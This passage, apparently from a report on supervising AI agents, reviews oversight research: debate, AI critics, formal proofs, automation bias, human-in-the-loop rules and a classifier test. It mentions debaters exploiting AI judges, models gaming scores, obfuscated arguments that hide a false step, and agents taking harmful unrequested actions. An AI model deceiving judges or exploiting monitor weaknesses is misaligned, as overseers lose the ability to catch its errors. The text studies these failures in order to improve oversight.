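| Test | Options | Accuracy on the whole test | Estimate from a sample of known answers | From the same number of exclusions | From known answers and extra exclusions |
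|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The last column gives more weight to whichever kind of evidence is more precise. This reduces the standard error but can't correct for an unlucky sample, as the GPQA result shows. The exclusions came closest on GPQA, but that was mostly luck, because their error was more than nine points.

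Exclusions can also guide the design of an AI system. Yin and colleagues gave them to two programs that search for better ways to organise a model's work, and the resulting systems beat human-designed ones on three tests. The team tried two versions of the score and reported the better one, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the known answers, without involving any specialists, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliable a real cardiologist's exclusions would be. If specialists wrongly excluded the correct answer 5% of the time, a system with a true accuracy of 70% would pick the excluded answer on 13% of questions, and its estimated accuracy would fall to 61%.

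The estimate also fails if the excluded answer isn't chosen at random from the wrong ones. Suppose specialists tend to rule out the most tempting wrong answer, and that answer accounts for 60% of the system's errors. Its *q* rises from 10% to 18%, and the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 46%. If specialists rule out only absurd answers, which account for 10% of the system's errors, the estimate rises to 91%. Overestimating accuracy would be more dangerous for a supervisor deciding whether to trust the system. Yin and colleagues prevent both errors by having the software choose which specialist to ask, and they point to existing methods for handling biased or mistaken exclusions. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which most agent work doesn't have.

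A supervisor with only one system to check can often do better by asking the specialist in whatever the system named. If the system says "heart disease", a cardiologist's yes or no shows whether it is right, just as knowing the correct answer would. With four options, a random exclusion exposes only one error in three, but random exclusions are more useful when a firm wants to collect judgements once and reuse them to compare many systems.

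### When the judgement depends on the whole

Some things can be seen only by looking at all the parts together. In a mystery novel, a detail in the second chapter may matter only at the end, so someone summarising that chapter has no reason to include it. Wu and colleagues also mention love or resentment that builds up through details too small for a chapter summary. Ought found the same problem within a single paragraph, where a reviewer conveyed that a film was good by describing its scenes, though no single sentence showed much about its quality. Judges could likewise miss the circular measurement in the agent's paper on personality traits if one saw only the training and another saw only the word counts, because each could have approved their own part.

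Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a question into parts can be useful even if the split is inefficient or incomplete. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from their answer, and the next round can start from the improved model. The trained model learns to answer the original question directly, without having to split it, and may learn to treat the problem as a whole.

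This is a good answer to the worry that splitting wastes effort, but a weaker one to the worry about mistakes. The method has no outside measure of a good answer and relies on the person to combine the parts correctly. If the person accepts a plausible combination that is wrong, the model learns the mistake and carries it into the next round. In the toy problems, the program always combined the parts correctly, but Ought's human judges often missed a gap between the evidence and the claim.

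Dividing the work by question is better than cutting the material into pieces. Someone judging a summary of a long novel could ask an AI to find every scene in which one sister gives way to the other, then read those scenes together. The resentment that disappeared from the chapter summaries might then be obvious. Wu and colleagues similarly propose that a model could learn how to split a task and that judges could go back to the original text, though they doubt that a learned split would solve every case.

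For the personality paper, the useful question is whether the measurement could give a high score just because of the words used in training. An expert could put that question on a reusable list for non-experts, like the developer's list of tests for the office manager.

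## Giving the judge an AI adviser, critic or debate

When no expert is available to write such a list, a supervisor could ask an AI system to suggest questions or to judge whether the work is right. But the AI adviser may be wrong too, and a person who needs its help will have trouble noticing.

### Scoring non-experts against people who know

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test design for this problem called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who know less about the subject than the model does, and experts, who know enough to judge its answers. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the results at the end. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position everyone would be in with a model better than any expert, except that here the experts can check the results.

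*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial that used answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions and questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. They could chat with a model that was often wrong.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
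|---|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. Some asked it for separate facts before asking for an answer. Others asked it whether each option was true or false, starting a new conversation for each one, or asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

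The trial had only five participants per task, and Bowman and colleagues left out one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. The others saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, something a supervisor usually can't do. They also accepted some false claims that the model made confidently. When the weighted vote on an exam question reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time.

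### Why people failed to beat the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those data in *Confirmation bias* and found a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants were less likely to be right when they talked to the model for more than one turn. They may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. A person and a model working this way can score higher together than either would alone, without anyone detecting an error, because each knows things the other doesn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know. However, people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, which could also explain the lower accuracy in longer conversations. Copying is also a weaker explanation for the results on the story questions, where participants could check the model's claims against the text.

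Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on topics that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the chat study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could then change their answers. They knew that the model was usually right, and its answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the chat, one for each option.

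The chats raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but copying the model would have given 75%. The earlier rule for stepping in, *q* > *s* / (*r* + *s*), helps explain the shortfall. Participants rescued 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong (38%), and the overall score implies that they spoiled about 18% of those it got right. At those rates, relying on their own judgement would beat copying only if the model were wrong more than about 32% of the time, and it was wrong 25% of the time. Participants deserve credit for only some of the rescues, because in 20 of the 72 the model switched to supporting the right answer during the chat.

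Reading both arguments didn't significantly change overall accuracy (73%, compared with 69% without them). It did help on questions the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

The research study gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions worth researching, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants would have done at least as well by accepting every answer, and their research took about 1,700 hours in total if everyone kept to 20 minutes.

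After the research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even though later participants were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects the answer to be right and confirms one claim in it may become more confident in all of it.

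In one Lojban question, for example, participants had to choose between two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". Both began with the same Lojban words for "At the funeral, I". GPT-4's list suggested checking those words, which could show that GPT-4 had been right about something but couldn't help anyone choose between the translations. Subject experts thought that only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to help.

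Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI help, and averaged 73%. The best two scored 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. This group was small and wasn't part of the randomised comparison, so it isn't enough evidence that GPT-4's answers held good researchers back. But a supervisor who wants an independent check has some reason to do the research before reading the agent's conclusion.

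### How a debate works

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second adviser with a reason to attack the first. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used these steps:

1. Two debaters each defend one of two possible answers to a question.
2. The judge, who knows less than the debaters, states how likely each answer seems.
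3. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
4. The judge asks questions and updates the probabilities, and the debaters reply in turn, quoting evidence and attacking each other's arguments.
5. The judge ends the debate when another round no longer seems worth the time.

Each debater scores more the higher the probability that the judge finally gives to their answer. The judge's score is

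log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued the debate. A judge who puts 80% on the correct answer and stops at once scores −0.32. Taking three more rounds to reach 90% gives −0.30, which is barely worth it. A judge who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.3, so false certainty is expensive.

Debate is based on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because every part of the liar's defence must hold up and the opponent needs to find only one weak point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a software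 library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the firm runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the change.

Like amplification, debate splits a large question into smaller ones, but the debaters follow only the part they disagree about, so nobody has to answer them all.

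Developers could also use the judge's decisions to train the debaters. This would teach the models to make claims that an informed opponent can't refute if honest arguments win, but to lie more convincingly if judges prefer polished lies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence for both possibilities. In one experiment, debate training reduced the tendency of models to game their scores. In another, it made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge.

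### What happened with human judges

Michael and colleagues tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. The debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges heard only one expert, a "consultant", who defended the wrong answer half the time.

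Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilled experts would make the first problem less common and the second more common. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

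Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that more persuasive AI debaters made judges more accurate, as expected, while more persuasive consultants had the opposite effect. The 21 human judges also differed less from one another after debates than after consultancy, mainly because wrong consultants misled some judges much more easily than others.

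In these experiments the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, so a debate could supply missing evidence. A supervisor of an AI agent can often see all the code but doesn't understand it. Carro and colleagues report that earlier work found no consistent benefit from debate over answering directly when AI judges could see everything the debaters could.

Two newer studies asked people to judge factual claims on which they might already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19 before 68 people, half of whom held mainstream scientific views and half sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Their five experiments had 507 participants, but the percentages imply that only about 92 judged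 the main debates. In both studies, the single adviser was as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one.

| Experiment | Help given | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

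In the COVID-19 study, when a judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, the judge ended up wrong about half the time. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage was smaller and could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues' result looks larger, but it is harder to interpret. Their debate group started almost nine points below the 50% that guessing would give, so accuracy would have risen by that much even if the debates had merely left everyone confused and guessing. The final figure of 57.6% comes from about 92 judges, which gives it a margin of error of around ten points either way. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

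Combining several people's judgements produced a better result. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing, so a firm with three reviewers might do better to collect their verdicts separately than to hold a meeting.

Replacing the human judges with AI would be cheaper, but the results depended on the model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this may be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

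In all these comparisons, the single adviser is wrong half the time by design. This tests how well judges resist a bad argument, but a supervisor may have an agent that is right 90% of the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern model that chose and defended its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment isn't such a test, because they also told their adviser which side to take.

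### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the judge is careful and the honest debater is as capable as the dishonest one. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into many hard ones, so that the opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called it "obfuscated arguments".

Suppose an AI claims that a billing program can never refund a customer twice. It divides the claim into 200 smaller ones, each about a different route through the code. One is false, but nobody knows which, and checking any of them takes a day. The AI's honest opponent in the debate has seen a double refund in a test, so it knows the argument fails, but it has only a one in 200 chance of naming the false step by guessing. The judge can't simply believe a debater who says "one of these is wrong", because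 a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this kind of obfuscation appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning it.

Prover-estimator debate changes who has to find a mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge. If neither side can find a flaw, Bob wins.

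In a simplified version of the billing example, Bob gives each of the 200 claims a 99.5% chance of being true, which is correct if one of them is false and he doesn't know which. Alice has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. She doesn't know which claim is false either, so she gains almost nothing on average whichever probability she disputes, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

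But Alice would also lose if all 200 claims were true, since each of Bob's numbers would then be only half a percentage point too low. The method can't distinguish a sound argument from a faulty one when the conclusion depends on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change how likely the main claim is to be true.

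A stable argument for the billing program might rest on three safeguards, any one of which prevents a double refund. The button locks after a click, the program refuses to refund more than the order was worth, and the payment service ignores repeated requests. Bob could cast serious doubt on the conclusion only by giving each of the three a substantial chance of failing. Alice could then pick one and show that it works.

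The main theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: an honest prover who has a stable way to split the problem into parts she can solve can win against any dishonest estimator.
- Soundness: an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

When stability fails, the method rejects some true claims but still guards against false ones. This is sensible for an agent about to move money, but less so when a firm would have to throw away an agent's correct work. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the theorem's first published definition of stability. The proof assumes that people answer the final small questions correctly, and it doesn't show that real models would learn these strategies in training.

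### AI critics

A simpler arrangement has one AI do the work and another look for mistakes, while the supervisor reads the objections. This is most useful when the critic gives an example that anyone can try. If it reports that refunding half of a $40 order twice leaves a balance of $40, the office manager can test that in two minutes. He doesn't have to trust the critic, just as he doesn't have to trust whoever proposed 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051. The critic has also picked a risk that matters, which is the step reviewers most often missed in *Looks Fine to Me*.

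An objection such as "the error handling may be fragile" gives the office manager nothing to try. Suppose, using invented rates, that a critic objects to 80% of faulty jobs and 20% of sound ones, and that one job in ten is faulty. Only about 31% of its objections would concern a faulty job. False alarms matter most to a non-expert. The developer can dismiss a bad objection quickly, but the office manager may send it back to the agent, which could break working code while trying to address it. If he ignores vague objections instead, he will miss some real faults.

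A critic also has to know something that the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed a judge a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's verdict or argument. According to Carro and colleagues, this helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It didn't help on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage. Being able to do the task isn't enough to make a model a good critic. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models often failed to find an input that would break a subtly faulty program, even when they could write a correct program themselves.

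If the same model does the work and criticises it, the critic may miss errors because it shares the misunderstandings that caused them. Suppose half of an agent's errors are of this kind and the critic catches none of them, but it catches 80% of the rest. It would then catch 40% of all errors. Adding a second copy that searched independently would raise this to only 48%, and no number of copies could raise it above 50%. A critic built on a different model might do better, but it could have learned some of the same misconceptions from similar training data.

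Carro and colleagues' results give some evidence that variety helps panels of AI judges. The accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly after discussion, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be chance. In panels of seven that mixed several companies' models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had different instructions about the sort of person each judge should imitate, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference.

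Even when a good critic reports no errors, the supervisor can't be sure whether there are none or the critic missed them.

### Letting a computer check the proof

In mathematics, a program can remove that doubt about the reasoning. It can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and it rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, however convincing the explanation sounds.

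Without such a proof, checking advanced work takes rare expertise. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such work is hard to verify without expert review. In August the company published solutions to ten other problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reported that a 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs of all ten results. The proofs did not use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the AI produced the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI helped turn them into Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness.

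Formal proofs could save experts a lot of time. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which would take one expert about 14 years to check at a week each. If a result has a complete formal proof, a computer can check the reasoning. A person still has to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any assumptions added to Lean's standard ones.

These are much shorter than the proof, but they still need careful reading, because the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the billing firm wants a proof that its program never refunds more than a customer paid. An agent writes this in Lean as "the amount paid minus the amount refunded is never below zero", with both amounts as whole numbers of cents. The checker accepts the proof. But subtraction stops at zero for the type of whole number that Lean uses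 for counting, so 4,000 minus 9,000 is 0. The statement would be true even if the program refunded $90 on a $40 order.

The programmers who judged AI-written assertions recognised only about half of the incorrect ones, even though each was a single line in a language they knew. The owner of the billing firm would probably approve the Lean statement because it matches what she asked for in English. A correct version would state that the amount refunded is never greater than the amount paid, but she would need someone who knows Lean to explain why the difference matters.

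## Does a human in the loop improve outcomes?

The billing firm could have its developer learn Lean, read every formal statement and approve every change the agent makes. Companies and lawmakers often propose this kind of safeguard, known as keeping a human in the loop. How well it works depends partly on how the job affects the person doing it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this effect in industrial plants and aircraft.

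### The work that automation leaves to people

Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator. In a chemical plant, for example, the operator may spend most of the day watching the controls and take over only when something goes wrong. By then the process is probably behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But skills fade when people stop using them, and Bainbridge points out that even an experienced operator may have become inexperienced after a long time monitoring.

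Knowledge fades in the same way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember most easily what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators wouldn't have those skills. The billing firm's developer can judge the refund code because she wrote the program around it. If agents write all the code for the next five years, she will know the program less well, and whoever replaces her may never know it properly.

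Even a skilled operator needs time to work out what a process is doing. Bainbridge describes operators of manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A developer called in to help an agent that has been running for three hours has had no such preparation.

Bainbridge cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

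Her most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Non-experts have this problem with today's agents, and experts will have it wherever agents become better than they are.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and that they shut themselves down where this is simple and cheap. Automatic shutdown suits coding agents better than aircraft, because a firm can usually pause an agent for an hour while a developer works out what happened, whereas a plane can't stop in mid-air.

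Bainbridge explains why a supervisor might fail, but she doesn't measure how often this happens or determine whether a supervisor with declining skills still does more good than harm.

### Comparing the combination with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which draws on 420 almost entirely different papers. The table gives the effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals:

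| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, +0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone, and −0.23 means that the average human-AI combination did better than only about 41% of the scores achieved by the better partner alone.

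On average, the combinations clearly beat people alone, as the first row shows. They did worse than the stronger partner, which was often the AI. People often misreport this second result as showing that combinations do worse than either a person or an AI alone, and both papers contain sentences to much the same effect. Comparing combinations with the stronger partner is also slightly unfair to them, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck.

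The 2024 result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experimental design that other researchers had used on several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
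| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review, for example, has little basis for judging when the AI is wrong. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, giving a person the final say will lower average accuracy on more and more tasks as AI improves.

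The type of task mattered too. The effect of combining people and AI was negative (−0.27) when people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving or rejecting something. It was positive (+0.19) when people created something, such as a text or an image, though this result could have been due to chance. Recchia and colleagues note that, despite the overall loss, the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023.

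The loss in the update makes it less likely that generative AI has solved the problem. But only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so more than nine-tenths of them can't show whether the person added anything to the AI. AI agents searched for the update's papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English, which probably leaves out much of the work on the newest models.

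Neither review was mainly about supervision. Most of the experiments in the 2024 review measured average performance on separate decisions, which can hide the benefit of preventing a few serious errors. In a hypothetical example, an agent working alone on 1,000 jobs makes 40 small errors that take ten minutes each to fix and two serious ones that take 100 hours each. With a supervisor, there are 60 small errors and one serious one. The share of jobs done correctly falls from 95.8% to 93.9%, but the time lost to errors falls from 207 hours to 110. Supervision therefore saves time overall if it takes less than about six minutes per job. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person may be worth including if they prevent rare and very costly errors.

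Supervisors therefore need to catch the serious errors in particular, and research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they will.

### When the advice gets worse

Automation bias leads even experienced professionals to accept wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes earlier research in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule a computer's advice in 33% to 48% of the cases where it was wrong. In another study, physicians read heart tracings more accurately with correct advice, but when the advice was occasionally wrong, they did far worse than they would have unaided.

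Physicians also make the opposite mistake. According to the medical review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, they frequently dismiss accurate AI recommendations in favour of their first impressions. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore only replace one error with the other, unless it makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

Long use of a reliable system may make its errors harder for people to notice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported their thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

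*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested physicians with an AI that became less reliable. According to Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

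Despite these poor results, the physicians did correct some of the AI's errors. In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer came from a physician who had disagreed with it. Always copying the AI would have given 90% accuracy at the start and 0% at the end. The physicians' accuracy was about nine percentage points lower than that at the start and about 58 points higher at the end. On those figures, letting them decide raises average accuracy only if the AI is in complete failure, as in the last stage, more than about 13% of the time. How much harm the advice did also depends on how well the physicians would have done without it.

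A hospital could find such a failure much more easily by running the AI on cases with known answers. An AI that is normally right 90% of the time would almost never get ten such cases wrong in a row. Thirty cases would usually reveal a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%. Neely reports that the trial's researchers also favour checks by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions that no single reviewer could.

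The trial also tested a popular remedy meant to keep the AI's answer from anchoring physicians' judgement. One group had to assess each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer. This didn't improve performance, and in the final stage the group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial had only 48 physicians, so the gap isn't strong evidence that the remedy does harm, but it is a reason not to assume that the remedy works.

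Neely notes that this was a laboratory task on one skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that most real systems fail less abruptly. The final stage was also unusual because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and images. The result is better evidence about whether people notice that a tool has deteriorated than about the errors of an agent working as usual.

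### Rules that require a human

Many rules nevertheless depend on human review. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Spatola reports that new US state laws also require human review when public agencies use AI.

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can make matters worse. He starts from evidence that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then give false reassurance by making faulty systems look safe enough to use. For example, suppose a welfare office uses a program that wrongly flags many claimants as fraudulent. The office can point out that a caseworker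 reviews every flag, but if caseworkers nearly always agree with the program, the review changes little. The caseworkers may be blamed for the program's errors, and the office may never have to explain why it uses the program at all.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the case.

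The strength of Green's argument depends on what the system replaces. If caseworkers previously decided alone, the meta-analyses suggest that they may decide better with AI, even if they overrule it badly. But an average across hundreds of experiments is weak evidence about one program in one welfare office, so Green's demand that the office provide evidence is reasonable whether or not human review usually helps.

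The EU's AI Act goes further than asking for a person's approval. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants or banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
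- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system.

An agent that adds a refund button wouldn't normally fall under Article 14, but one that decides which people may buy on credit probably would.

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. Mitchell and colleagues observe that such governance rules barely address whether people can realistically provide the oversight they require at each decision. For instance, a developer can warn overseers about automation bias, but knowing about the bias may not be enough to protect them from it.

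Nobody yet knows how the article will work in practice. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, warn against relying on clinicians' vigilance to keep AI safe. The legal scholar Nicholson Price proposes testing medical AI with minimal clinician oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). Once the system was in use, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples. Such a test would show how safe the AI is without help, because an expert clinician taking part may catch errors that a tired one would miss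 in practice. But a spot-check doesn't protect a patient whose case isn't in the sample, so the AI has to be good enough before the hospital starts using it.

### Approving each action or watching the whole

The most direct form of oversight for AI agents is to have a person approve every action. In February 2026, Anthropic argued against making this compulsory because it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

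Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands. Auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

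The published counts also show how little a person would add to the classifier:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a person had to approve everything the classifier allowed, the two together would stop 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Suppose approving a request takes ten seconds and a dangerous command causes ten hours of damage. Under the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile, asking a person about every command without a classifier is worthwhile if more than about one command in 490 is dangerous. With the classifier already in place, it is worthwhile only if more than about one in 20 is, and a firm whose agent is that dangerous should stop using it. If a mistake would cause thousands of hours of damage instead of ten, though, even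 the small extra protection from asking a person could be worth the interruptions.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The drop may also be partly a selection effect, because testers who click without reading reach their 50th request sooner.

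Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to care what a command would do. The comparison also leaves out how often each side blocks safe commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and it would be useful for a group with no commercial interest to repeat the test.

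Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model judged the harm.

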